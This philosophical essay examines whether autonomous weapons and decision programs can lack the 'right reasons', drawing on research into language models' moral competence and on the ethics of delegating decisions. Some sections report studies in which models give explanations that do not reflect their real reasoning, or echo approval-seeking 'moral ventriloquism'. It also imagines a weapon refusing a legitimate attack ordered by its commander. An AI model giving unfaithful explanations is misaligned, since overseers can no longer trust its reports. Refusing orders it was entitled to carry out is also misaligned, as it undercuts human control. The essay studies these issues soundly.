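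The objection about climates is the one that matters for machines, and global consequentialists could answer it in several ways. One is to point out that we say "ought" of things that have no reasons, as in "the train ought to be here by now" or, on Thomson's account, "a toaster ought to toast bread". But the first is a prediction and the second applies the standard for toasters, and neither is a moral demand.

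Global consequentialists can also distinguish what somebody ought to *do* from what ought to *be*. "Children ought not to get leukaemia" makes sense, though it isn't advice to children or to their blood cells. It seems to mean that it is very bad that some children get leukaemia, and perhaps also that we should try to prevent it. Or global consequentialists can give up "ought" and "right" for climates and say only which climate would be best. I think they lose very little by doing so. But every one of these answers protects the theory by turning "the climate ought to be different" into a claim about what is good or bad. The same treatment turns "the machine ought to have had better reasons" into the claim that it would be better if the machine had them.

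For a global consequentialist, whether it would be better depends on what would happen, and the machine in the right-reasons objection never attacks the wrong people. Its lack of reasons might still have other bad effects. For example, people living near the front may be more afraid of a weapon that can't be moved by pity, even if it is no more likely to hurt them. That fear would count against using the weapon, but a rumour about an ordinary missile could cause the same fear.

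### Where "morally deficient" belongs

The theories in this debate mostly disagree about particular moral words, and it helps to take the words separately.

"Bad" requires less of the thing it describes than other terms of moral judgement do. Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, recall the traditional distinction between moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. A natural evil can be bad without anyone having acted. So the avalanche that Purves and colleagues mention in a note can be a terrible thing, and so can a machine that kills people at random.

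A bad result is not enough to make something unjust. An earthquake that kills only the poorest people in a city is not unjust, though the building regulations that left them in unsafe houses may be. We use the word for rules and arrangements that treat people in a certain way and that people could change. A hospital program that ranks two equally sick patients by postcode is a set of such rules, so it can be unjust even though it doesn't act on reasons.

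To say that something did *wrong* is to say that it did what it ought not to have done, and Streumer argues convincingly that "ought" requires someone who could have taken a reason into account. Semler's minimum of intentional action and moral concepts seems about right, and it excludes the email filter. To be blameworthy, the agent must also be responsible for what it did.

"Morally deficient" can belong with "bad" and "unjust" or with "wrong" and "blameworthy". An election law can be morally deficient if it makes no provision for blind voters, and nobody would accuse the speaker of confusing a law with a person. A targeting program is morally deficient in the same way if it can't recognise a surrender. Like "bad" and "unjust", these judgements can apply to things without reasons. But a person can also be morally deficient because he doesn't care whom he hurts. That judgement is about how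 he responds to reasons, so it belongs with "wrong" and "blameworthy", even if we decide not to blame him.

Purves and colleagues say that the weapon lacks the right reasons for killing. Their criticism is therefore like the one of the callous person rather than the one of the election law, and it doesn't apply to a weapon that cannot act for reasons. They can't easily argue instead that the weapon is deficient in the way the law is, because they have assumed that the weapon recognises every surrender and spares everyone it should.

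Critics who call autonomous weapons morally deficient might do better to call their use unjust. The losing side has a complaint against a judge who decides a case by tossing a coin, and if all of a country's courts worked that way, we would call the system unjust. If soldiers are also entitled to have someone consider whether to kill them, an army that leaves the decision to a machine treats them unjustly, though the machine itself is no more morally deficient than the coin.

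## Whether any machine acts for reasons

The category-mistake reply answers the right-reasons objection to a machine only if that machine cannot act for reasons. Defenders of the reply can take this premise from Purves and colleagues, who wrote in 2015. Whether the premise is true has since become a harder question, because language models, programs trained on huge amounts of human writing, can now produce long discussions of moral reasons.

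### Whether algorithms rule out reasons

Purves and colleagues hold that nothing that runs on algorithms can have beliefs or desires. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, such as long division, and long division has no beliefs or desires. But that doesn't show that something built out of such steps can't have them. Semler cites a comparison by Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner: a piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, but it would be silly to conclude that a piano can't produce harmony. Arandjelović argues that human interpretation must be mechanical too, since the brain obeys the laws of physics just as a boiling kettle does. If mechanical steps ruled out acting for reasons, people couldn't act for reasons either.

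Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, ask whether a machine can depart from its algorithm. They say a cash machine that pays out the right amount is reliable but not honest. A rich politician may give to the poor out of kindness or for publicity, so we can ask whether he acts from a principle or merely in line with it. They don't see how this question could arise for a machine that can only follow its algorithm. They are right about the cash machine, but the politician can't depart from the workings of his brain either. We can still ask whether kindness or the prospect of publicity moves him to give, and a machine's algorithm might also let different things move it.

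For Arandjelović, a reason is just stored knowledge that moves an agent to act. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stores a map of a flat and turns round at the stairs. The map represents the drop and makes the cleaner turn, so on this definition the cleaner has a reason to turn if it is an agent. But the definition doesn't settle whether it is an agent, which is what we wanted to know. If we leave agents out of the definition, it covers far too much, because a kitchen scale that stores the weight of a bowl and subtracts it from the total would be acting for a reason.

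The definition also omits desire, which is half of the belief-and-desire account. On that account, knowing about the stairs gives someone a reason to stop only if she would rather not fall. Arandjelović shows that artificial neurons can store reasons just as well as biological ones can, but he doesn't say which of the things they store are reasons.

### Hooker's test

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, offers a stricter test. Under it, behaviour is an action if we can explain it both as the result of biology or circuitry and, reasonably, by the reasons the agent gives for it. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only the biological explanation, but a man who holds his breath because he has heard that this stops hiccups acts for a reason, even if it is a poor one.

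Hooker imagines a household robot that doesn't do the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says its joints are beginning to rust. When she asks how it knows, it says a mechanic found the rust at a check-up and advised it to avoid water until he could apply a coating. Hooker thinks the owner can rationally treat the robot as an agent if she can routinely talk to it like this, even when she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

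The test correctly excludes the kitchen scale. But suppose the robot really skipped the dishes because an update had deleted the kitchen from its map, and a separate program made up the story about rust. The answers would be consistent, and the owner could reasonably believe them until she looked at the map. Whether the robot acted for a reason can't depend on whether she has looked. Hooker's test therefore needs Davidson's condition that the reasons the machine gives are the ones that produced its behaviour.

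Hooker also concludes that a truly autonomous machine has to be ethical. He argues that if I lie because it is convenient, I commit myself to the view that everyone should lie when it is convenient. But then nobody would believe anyone, and my lie wouldn't work. He thinks such self-defeating reasons can't explain behaviour, so unethical behaviour isn't action. If he were right, the right-reasons objection could never apply to a machine, because any machine that acted for reasons would act for acceptable ones. But liars do have reasons, and so does the corrupt minister, whose plan to enrich her husband explains her tax on sugary drinks.

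### Semler on beliefs and desires

Semler thinks that machines could in principle act for reasons but that existing ones don't, because they have no mental states. She tests existing machines against two theories of what a mental state is.

According to Daniel Dennett, something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is a good way to explain and predict its behaviour. Semler takes "good" to mean "useful". She argues that "possible" would be too weak, since we could say that a volcano erupts because it wants to, and that "indispensable" would be too strong, since we could in principle explain even people by their neurons. She also argues that attributing beliefs to chatbots isn't useful enough. When ChatGPT invents a fact, its training data or the wording of the question explains this better than a false belief does.

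One of her examples is the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and answers questions about it. If a chatbot regenerates its final answer, it may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers, so it never had one object in mind. She also describes experiments by Tom McCoy and colleagues, in which language models were better at decoding messages that were common phrases, and better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse order. That is what we would expect from a system that has learned which words are likely to follow which.

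On the other theory, mental states are internal representations of things in the world. Critics doubt that a model trained only on text could have any. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people talking. It could chat convincingly, but they think it would fail if the other islander asked for help building a weapon from things around him, because it has never connected the words with things like sticks or mud. David Chalmers has argued that a being without senses could still learn about the world from what others told it. Semler answers that this shows only that such a being is possible, not that a program that predicts words is one.

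Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein think that language models satisfy the main conditions for having representations. They cite experiments suggesting that models represent how the world works. For instance, a model trained on records of Othello games seemed to keep track of the board. Semler replies that other tests show these internal representations breaking down, and that people who attribute such abilities to machines have the burden of proof.

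Much of her evidence comes from models of 2023 and 2024. For example, she mentions failures at multiplication and planning, which are now weak evidence because later models reason far better. The example of twenty questions is less dated, because it concerns how a chatbot arrives at its answer, not how clever it is. But it shows only that the chatbot had no particular object in mind. If the chatbot has said that the object is an animal, and then names only animals, it may still have believed that the object was an animal.

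Semler's test of usefulness may also give a different result for newer systems. Suppose a language model is looking for a fault in a company's website. If an engineer says, "It thinks the fault is in the login page," her colleague knows which files the model will open next. "It predicts likely words" is also true, but he can't work out from it which files the model will open. Semler allows that we might have more reason to attribute mental states to systems that use tools.

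She also thinks that a real agent has to keep learning. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, would go on breaking a newly introduced rule however many games it lost. But continued learning seems too strict a condition for acting for reasons. Some people with brain damage can't form lasting new memories, yet they still put the kettle on because they want tea.

### Semler on moral reasons

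Even if a machine has reasons, they may not be moral ones. Semler considers Patrick Butlin's argument that some machines act for reasons without having desires. Butlin has in mind reinforcement learning systems, which try things out and adjust their behaviour to get more reward. Some of these systems also learn what tends to follow from what, and use this to look several steps ahead. Butlin says the facts they use this way count in favour of certain actions relative to the system's goal, as a person's reasons do.

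Developers use a related method to make chatbots polite and safe. People rank possible answers, a separate program learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the chatbot to give answers that would rank highly. Semler argues that when the chatbot refuses to make a sexist remark, it is following human preferences. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would otherwise stop talking to him. If the people ranking the answers had preferred sexist remarks, the chatbot would have made them. So it acts at best *in accordance with* moral reasons, like Kant's shopkeeper.

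The comparison is good, but the point about rankings proves less than Semler thinks. A boy who grows up among people who laugh at sexist jokes will probably tell them too. If he grows up among people who don't laugh, he may avoid such jokes at first to please his parents and later because he sees that they are demeaning. How he acquired the habit doesn't determine why he avoids the jokes now. Semler replies that children learn to reflect on moral principles, and that this kind of training doesn't seem to give machines the same ability. But that is a claim about what the finished model can do, and we can't establish it just from how the model was trained.

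She concludes that current systems have only minimal moral competence. They pick up some morally important features of what people write to them, but they don't treat these features as moral reasons, and they lack moral understanding.

### Responding to reasons and owning them

*Against Coercion* (2026) defends a more generous view, using an idea from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if it has a mechanism that, in at least some other situation, could recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and would then act on it. The agent need not be especially intelligent or usually do what is best. The paper holds that current language models arguably respond to reasons to some degree. For instance, a chatbot that has just suggested a satay sauce will suggest something else if the user mentions that her son is allergic to peanuts.

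A chatbot that only waits for questions and never starts anything might still be able to respond to reasons. *Against Coercion* argues that reasoning and initiating action go together in animals because of how animals evolved, and that one can occur without the other. This seems right, because a paralysed judge who can only answer yes or no could still decide a case for good reasons.

But weak responsiveness is a very low standard. A gambler who loses his wages every Friday meets it even if only a fire at the casino would keep him at home. A smoke alarm meets it too, unless we require the alarm to *recognise* the smoke as a reason, and Semler would ask whether the chatbot recognises the peanuts as one. *Against Coercion* also asks why a system that can respond to somebody else's reasons couldn't respond to its own. One answer is that the system would first need reasons of its own. The boy's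 allergy matters to his mother, but Véliz would say that nothing matters to the chatbot.

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) denies that reasons guide what language models produce. A model calculates how likely each possible next word is, then usually picks one partly at random. Keshet argues that this randomness isn't choice, and that a model doesn't commit itself to what it states. He is surely right that randomness isn't choice, since rolling a die doesn't make anyone freer. But the mention of peanuts changes the probabilities before the model picks a word, so any reasons would have their effect at that stage.

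The lack of commitment is a more serious problem. If a person says that lying is wrong, we expect her to stand by it tomorrow or explain why she has changed her mind. If a model never had any commitment, it breaks none by condemning a lie in one conversation and excusing the same lie in another. Researchers can test whether models contradict themselves like this.

### Answers that change for no good reason

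Julia Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence in a 2026 paper in *Nature*. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and competence means giving them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. This is close to the right-reasons objection's distinction between doing the right thing and doing it for the right reasons.

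Researchers can test for competence by changing a morally irrelevant detail. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral questions were highly sensitive to changes as small as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They concluded that some earlier findings about the moral views of language models don't hold.

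Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put one of thirty short stories before each moral question, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. The stories were unrelated to the questions and described things like a pleasant picnic, getting ready for work, or a foul smell. The researchers then calculated how likely the model was to follow the relevant moral rule. When the right answer was clear, unpleasant stories reduced this probability by more than 30 per cent on average in Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Across all four models, the average difference between unpleasant and neutral stories was at most a little over 10 per cent, so much of Llama's drop came from the presence of any story at all.

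GPT-4.1, a much bigger model, did better. Unpleasant stories made it somewhat less likely to follow the rules in the clear cases, but had no significant effect on its answers to two other sets of questions about judging other people's actions. The study therefore doesn't show that language models in general are this easy to distract, and it provides little evidence about newer and stronger ones.

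Irrelevant things influence people too. Some experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics question them. Even if the results are sound, a man who picks up a stranger's shopping outside a bakery may still do it because she dropped it. A person can act for a reason despite an irrelevant influence, as long as the reason is the main cause of the action. It is doubtful that anything like a reason is the main cause of what the smallest models do.

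### Knowing what matters

A model also has to notice a consideration before it can act on it. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy, Guyot et al., 2025) points out that most tests present moral problems with the important features already highlighted. When those features were hidden among irrelevant details, several models were significantly worse than people at finding them. Tests that hide the important features are fairly new. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar), a survey of 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical abilities of language models, warns that evaluations have concentrated on whether models match human judgements about carefully prepared cases.

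More recent results are encouraging. For *MoReBench*, an earlier set of moral dilemmas, philosophers listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should mention, and models' essays covered a disappointing share of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argued that this test was unfair because a good essay doesn't include every relevant point. They asked the models to list the relevant points, as the philosophers had. On 100 dilemmas, three leading models' lists captured between 83.6 and 89 per cent of the philosophers' points, while their essays had scored about 70 per cent.

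The result has some weaknesses. Another language model decided whether the points matched, and the models listed many more points than the philosophers did, which gave them more chances to match. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, captured 86.2 per cent, more than the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the task may not require much moral skill. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing a list shows what a model knows, and that organising the points into a reasonable answer is a different ability.

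Llama 3.2 3B captured 81.2 per cent of the philosophers' points, but Shaw and colleagues found that a version of the same model was easily distracted. The model could list most of what counts for and against an action, yet an irrelevant story could still change its choice. A psychopath who can tell what other people consider wrong but isn't moved by it has a similar gap between knowledge and action.

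Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks that even a machine that always gave the right moral answers would not be moral. He imagines Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car crash. If the doctors let the father die, his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps well that night. Sparrow finds this foolish, because the dilemma is Adam's own in a way that a calculation about his mortgage would not be. He also thinks that moral advice gets its force partly from the life of the person who gives it, so a machine can offer only a shallow imitation of ethics.

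Sparrow explains well what the app lacks because it has never had a father to lose. But not every moral reason is personal in this way. Someone who has never loved anybody could still pull a child out of the water because she is drowning. Sparrow's argument gives us more reason to doubt that a machine could fully understand Adam's situation than to doubt that it could act on any moral consideration at all.

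### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Hooker's test requires machines to give the reasons that actually produced their behaviour, and language models often fail to do so. As Semler reports, Miles Turpin and colleagues found that something in a question could bias a model's answer without being mentioned in the model's step-by-step explanation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites later work by Yanda Chen and colleagues, who found that two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, also routinely wrote out reasoning that didn't reflect how they reached their answers.

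Kasat and colleagues looked for a different kind of mismatch. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, such as whether to steal food, and collected more than 600 answers. Other language models classified the answers using Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment, through following social rules, to applying universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86 per cent of the answers, compared with about 20 per cent for people. In most models, the choice fitted the stated reasons fairly well, but some gave high-minded justifications for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", meaning that training has taught the models to sound like mature moral thinkers.

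The mismatch is hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and the same choice can have justifications at several stages. One person may refuse to steal food because he fears prison, and another because she respects the owner's rights. Kasat and colleagues also object that models reason at about the same stage whatever the dilemma, but a moral philosopher might do that too. They test whether the justification fits the choice, but they don't test whether one produced the other.

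An inaccurate explanation doesn't prove that a machine had no reasons. The corrupt minister may tell voters that she introduced her tax to protect children, and some people sincerely misdescribe their own motives, but they still act for real reasons. When a model leaves out what influenced its answer, asking it won't tell us whether the influence was a morally relevant feature or something like the position of an answer on the page, which is a cause but hardly a reason.

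Researchers can learn more by varying the details of a case. Haas and colleagues recommend varying both morally relevant and irrelevant ones. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but it matters whether the lie is part of planning her surprise party, and not whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday. One could test the hospital program by making a patient's pain worse in one version of her records and changing her postcode in another. If only the change in pain affects the program's choice, that is some evidence that it acts on pain.

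The questions also have to be new, because models have been trained on most existing moral puzzles and their answers. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues also warn of a "facsimile problem". If a test checks only whether answers are acceptable, a model may pass by imitating the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. They want some questions that a model can't answer well by guessing what people want to hear. Such questions could test Semler's claim that chatbots follow human approval. Suppose a user is proud of a plan that will cheat his sister out of her inheritance, and clearly hopes for praise. A model that only sought approval would praise him, while one that responded to the harm to his sister would not.

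Passing these tests would show that the right features influence a model's answers across many cases, but it wouldn't show whether the model has beliefs or cares about anyone. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that a stricter meaning of "moral competence" may also require motivation and concern for others. Current models don't have competence in that sense. Joshua May, one of Haas's co-authors, doesn't think current systems are competent even in the less demanding sense, but he thinks future ones might be.

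### Developers who want good values

Some developers have adopted a standard of motive for their own products. In the constitution it published for its Claude models, Anthropic says that it wants them to have good values and judgement, and that it doesn't rely only on rules for their behaviour. A model that behaved well merely to get approval would not meet this standard.

The standard weakens the comparison with a bicycle, which isn't deficient for lacking four steady wheels because nobody designed it to have them. On Millikan's account, a new invention gets its function from what its maker designed it to do, and these models were designed to have good values. If a company designs a model to be honest because honesty matters, and the model is honest only when this earns a high score, then the model is deficient because it lacks something it was supposed to have.

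But a company can't create a moral requirement just by announcing what it wants. If a manufacturer designed a bicycle to love its rider, the bicycle would fall short of the design, but we wouldn't call it cold-hearted. Similarly, if the model couldn't act for reasons at all, it would fall short of the company's aim but wouldn't be morally deficient. The aim is also no evidence that the company has achieved it.

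### If a machine does act for reasons

If a machine can act for reasons, its defenders can no longer reply that criticizing its reasons is a category mistake. Critics can no longer claim that the machine necessarily lacks the right reasons, and have to find out which reasons it has. One hospital program might choose a patient because she is in the most pain, and another might choose the same patient because this pleases the hospital's managers. The right-reasons objection would not apply to the first program, while the second would do the right thing for the wrong reason, like Kant's shopkeeper.

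The second program is the difficult case. Under the compromise that Semler's account suggested for the sociopathic soldier, we can criticise the program for caring about the managers and not the patient only if it acts intentionally and has moral concepts. A language model that can explain what is bad about pain, and apply the idea to new cases, at least appears to have such concepts. If it also has beliefs and goals, we can criticise it for ignoring the patient's pain. If it has neither, its ability to explain pain is no sign of bad character.

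In *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (2016), Jenkins and Purves, two of the original objectors, consider what would follow if machines became more like us. They observe that critics often worry that robots will lack abilities people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. This worry weakens as robots become more fully intelligent, but then we may be creating beings with moral standing and making them do our bidding. They conclude that it will be very hard to program machines to make moral decisions reliably, whether or not the machines are conscious.

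Their dilemma concerns reliability, so it doesn't directly support the right-reasons objection, which is about a machine that never makes a mistake. But it shows that giving machines reasons of their own would have drawbacks. A weapon that spared prisoners because it understood what their lives were worth might also refuse to attack a target that its commander had good grounds for attacking. If she then reprogrammed the weapon, she might wrong it, as Robillard warned. She could avoid that worry by using a weapon that isn't conscious, if Semler is right that a moral agent need not be conscious, and if only conscious machines have moral standing. Jenkins and Purves would still ask how a machine that had never felt pain could reliably judge how much pain matters.

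## Whether the fault lies with those who hand decisions to machines

A machine that can't act for reasons is not at fault for lacking good ones. But the people who put it in charge do have reasons, and both versions of the restriction principle allow us to judge them. Someone drawn to the right-reasons objection could therefore object to what these people did, arguing that some decisions call for the right reasons and that it is wrong to give such a decision to something that has no reasons.

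This claim is easier to examine in a case that doesn't involve war. Suppose a parole board has more cases than it can hear, so it adopts a program that reads each prisoner's file and decides whether to release them. The program has no beliefs or desires. It releases everyone who ought to go free and nobody else, and it prints an accurate list of the facts that determined each result. The board sends out the decisions without opening the files. Ruth, who is serving eight years for arson, gets a letter correctly refusing her parole. Has anyone wronged her?

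### Semler on turning actions into behaviour

Semler would probably place the fault with those who hand decisions to machines. In her example, an executive, Camilla, has to dismiss one of two employees and has no time to work out which. There is a right answer, though it is hard to find, and company policy lets her delegate the choice. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use an AI system. The coin is a bad idea because it is right only half the time. Semler stipulates that the assistant manager and the AI system would both pick the person Camilla would have picked after careful thought, and that both would give good reasons. Semler still thinks Camilla may delegate the choice to the assistant manager but not to the AI system.

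Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. When the assistant chooses, he forms beliefs and intentions and acts on them, so his choice is a moral action.
2. The AI system forms no beliefs or intentions, so its output is mere behaviour, as a gust of wind is.
3. Some decisions ought to be moral actions, especially when a lot is at stake for somebody.
4. So it is wrong to give such a decision to the system, even if the system decides correctly.

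The third step needs the most support, and Semler begins with the person affected. Marcel can demand an apology from an angry passer-by who pushes him, but not from the wind if it knocks him over. Semler concludes that it is valuable to be *able* to be wronged, though not to be wronged. Suppose Fabiana loses her job and thinks her colleague should have gone instead. If the assistant chose her, she can accuse the assistant of treating her unjustly, but if the system chose her, she can't accuse it of that.

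Semler argues that Fabiana is not better off in a situation where nobody can wrong her. She compares that situation to avoiding broken promises by never making any, which would deprive our friends of something worth having. She adds that if nobody can violate Fabiana's right to a fair decision, nobody can respect it either.

That last point is doubtful. A doctor might encrypt her patients' records so that even she can't open them without their consent, and this seems an excellent way to respect their privacy. A parole board that chose a faultless program because it wanted no prisoner to be unfairly refused parole could likewise say that it was respecting the prisoners.

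One could reply to Semler that Camilla can wrong Fabiana even if the system can't. Semler answers that this misidentifies the wrong, because Fabiana's grievance is that she lost her job unfairly, while all she could hold against Camilla is that Camilla used a machine. This doesn't fit well with Semler's claim that delegating a decision to a coin means committing oneself to acting on the result. If so, Camilla dismisses Fabiana, whatever she consulted first, and Fabiana can complain to her about the dismissal itself. Ruth can likewise complain to the board about being kept in prison, because the program only prints "refuse" and the board keeps her there.

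Semler also thinks delegation is bad for the people who delegate. She imagines a world in which everyone leaves all their moral decisions to reliable machines. People would do little that was morally significant except set the machines up. They would lose the skill of making hard decisions and become more distant from one another. Semler thinks something would be missing even if they took full responsibility for every result, because moral action is valuable in itself. The worry about skill is realistic for the parole board, whose members would soon be unable to tell whether the program had started to go wrong. But it gives Ruth no complaint of her own, and, as Semler acknowledges, such considerations may also count against leaving decisions to other people.

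Semler doesn't object to all delegation. She thinks it is fine to let a program arrange meetings, even though somebody has to wait longest. The person affected can also waive the claim to a human decision, so if Ruth preferred that the program decide, Semler would accept that. Following Danaher, she also allows that a machine might sometimes take over a tragic choice, in which every option leaves a moral stain on whoever chooses.

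The category-mistake reply doesn't apply here, because Semler is criticising Camilla, who can act for reasons. But when the criticism is of Camilla, the machine's lack of reasons shows that something is wrong only if people owe each other decisions made by agents. It is much easier to show that people owe each other *correct* decisions, which is what Ruth received.

Semler's view of future machines suggests that people may want more than the right reasons from whoever decides. She imagines machines that are genuine moral agents but aren't conscious. She would let one work as a mechanic and decide whether a customer with a sick cat at home may jump the queue. She would not let one decide whether to send a soldier on a mission that might be fatal, because that decision belongs to a relationship between the soldier and the commander. If this is right, a commander could act for all the right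 reasons and still be the wrong kind of agent for the role.

### What soldiers permit each other to do

Skerker and colleagues derive soldiers' claim to a decision made by an agent from a general account of public institutions. Residents of a reasonably just country have a duty to support the institutions that protect everyone's rights. Supporting the police includes giving up certain rights against them, which is why officers who follow the rules can arrest and question someone without wronging him. The duty extends to other countries' institutions, so a tourist has to obey the local police, and in wartime it extends to the enemy's army.

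From there the argument runs like this:

1. By enlisting, a soldier permits enemy soldiers to attack her within the rules of war, and she gains the same permission against them.
2. Whoever holds a permission must be able to judge when to use it and when to hold back, so only a being that can have duties can hold one.
3. Such a being must see moral rules as different from the rules of a game, which requires understanding what a person's life means to that person.
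4. An autonomous weapon has no plans to lose and no death to fear, so it can't understand this.
5. So soldiers have not permitted the weapon to attack them, and an enemy officer can't pass her own permission on to it.
6. So an officer who sends the weapon to select and kill soldiers violates their rights.

Skerker and colleagues say it would be "a kind of category mistake" to think that soldiers could cede their rights to a weapon. Defenders of the category-mistake reply say that a machine is the wrong kind of thing to blame. Skerker and colleagues use the idea against the weapon's users, adding that a machine cannot properly be authorised either.

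Skerker and colleagues support the claim that the officer can't pass on her permission with two comparisons. A client lets her accountant see her financial papers, but he may not send them to another firm. An executive may not hand over a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter. However, the accountant may surely put the client's figures through tax software, and it would be odd for the client to protest that she never gave the software permission to look. Sending the papers to another firm is a breach because people there can read them. The comparison therefore works only if the weapon is more like the firm than like the software. Skerker and colleagues think it is, because the weapon selects its own targets, whereas a soldier selects the targets for his gun. Robillard's dilemma challenges this point.

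The permission is also hypothetical. Skerker and colleagues ask what rules soldiers could accept, given their duties and the benefits to both sides. But soldiers on both sides might benefit from a rule that lets enemy *officers* use weapons that never fire on anyone who is surrendering. Officers can have duties, so this rule wouldn't give permission to a machine. Skerker and colleagues reply that an officer who sends a sophisticated weapon isn't the one who targets the victims, which again assumes that the weapon has taken over the killing.

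Their account of the police applies quite directly to Ruth. If residents let only officials who understand what prison is like decide to detain them, the board, but not the program, has permission to keep her there. Skerker and colleagues cite Peter Asaro's view that due process is essentially a right to question the rules and their application, and to appeal to human understanding. On that view, Ruth could insist that a board member hear her if she disputes the result. But the board could grant her this and keep the program, so the argument supports a right of appeal better than it supports a ban. A soldier killed by a weapon can't appeal, which may be the best reason to be stricter about weapons than about parole.

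This argument avoids the category-mistake reply, but it gives up much of the original objection. A submarine officer who launches a missile while thinking about lunch meets Skerker and colleagues' requirement, because he *could* have thought about the people it will kill. If the objection to machines was that nobody acts for the right reasons when a machine kills, it should apply to this officer too.

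### Sparrow's gap and the engineer's bridge

Sparrow's 2007 argument also concerns the people behind the weapon, but he objects that none of them is responsible. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and he asks whom a court should try for the crime.

*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) sets out Sparrow's reasoning about who is responsible when an autonomous military aircraft kills wrongly. On his account, the designers aren't responsible, because they built the aircraft to learn from experience and so couldn't predict or control what it would do. The commander isn't responsible either, just as an officer isn't when a subordinate disobeys an order. Nor is the aircraft, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. If engineers someday built one that could suffer, it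 would probably be a full moral agent whose life mattered, and sending it to war instead of a human being would bring no moral gain. Sparrow concludes that nobody is responsible for the deaths, and that it is wrong to fight by means that regularly have this result.

Simpson and Müller reject the comparison with a disobedient subordinate. A better comparison, which Sparrow himself mentions, is with child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people they killed. It is negligent to give a dangerous tool to someone who isn't competent to use it, even if they are nearly competent. A learner driver is nearly competent, for example, but it is still negligent to let her drive off alone.

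They then propose to treat autonomous weapons as engineered products, each with a tolerance level of the kind Riesen describes. The level depends on what the product is worth, what it would cost to make it safer, and who would suffer if it failed. If a bridge collapses because someone drove a seven-ton truck over it despite a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer allowed too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years swept the bridge away, there may be nobody to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge could have done more good elsewhere.

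Responsibility for a weapon is divided similarly. The government must set the tolerance level and test the weapon, engineers must build it to that standard, and commanders may use it only in the conditions it was designed for. Each is to blame for unjust deaths that result from failing in these duties. Some deaths may still be nobody's fault. If the standard permitted one attack on a civilian for every hundred attacks on combatants, a single dead civilian wouldn't show that anyone had failed to meet it. Simpson and Müller compare this to the malaria drug mefloquine. One patient's hallucinations don't show that the drug causes them too often, and its manufacturer may owe the patient compensation without deserving blame. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, also holds that responsibility stays with the people who design a system and delegate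 authority to it. That is compatible with a few deaths being nobody's fault, since someone can be responsible for putting things right without having done wrong.

So Simpson and Müller accept a gap in blame, provided the risks are fair. They explain what they mean by fairness with an example that they adapt from James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect 40 of them to die. A government could reduce the number in different ways:

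| Policy | What happens to each person's risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Halve every risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Concentrate the risk | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Spare half completely | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Concentrating the risk saves more lives than halving it for everyone, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die for the sake of the rest. Sparing half completely is also unequal, but it leaves everybody safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can also reduce everyone's risk unequally. The soldiers they replace face no risk, and enemy civilians face less than they would from human soldiers. It is wrong to use the weapons if they put civilians in more danger than soldiers would, or in more danger than is technologically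 unavoidable.

The same test works for parole if we drop the assumption that the program is perfect. Suppose the old board wrongly refused 120 out of 1,000 prisoners who would be safe to release, and the program wrongly refuses 70. But among the 100 of these 1,000 prisoners who have no home to go to, wrongful refusals rise from 12 to 20. The program is better overall but still unfair to the homeless prisoners. The board should keep hearing those cases itself until somebody fixes the program.

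This is a good answer to Sparrow's question about whom to blame when a machine makes a mistake. It doesn't answer Ruth, because the program made no mistake in her case. But it is hard to see how a responsibility gap would help her either. Skerker and colleagues point out that if a weapon never goes wrong, it is mysterious why it should matter that nobody would be accountable if it did.

### Respect and dignity

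Sparrow has since put more weight on respect. If hostility is a relation between persons, as Nagel held, an attacker must at least acknowledge whatever makes the victim a legitimate target. Sparrow argues that when an autonomous weapon selects the victim, in a sense nobody decides whether he should live or die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful. Others argue similarly that being killed by a robot violates human dignity.

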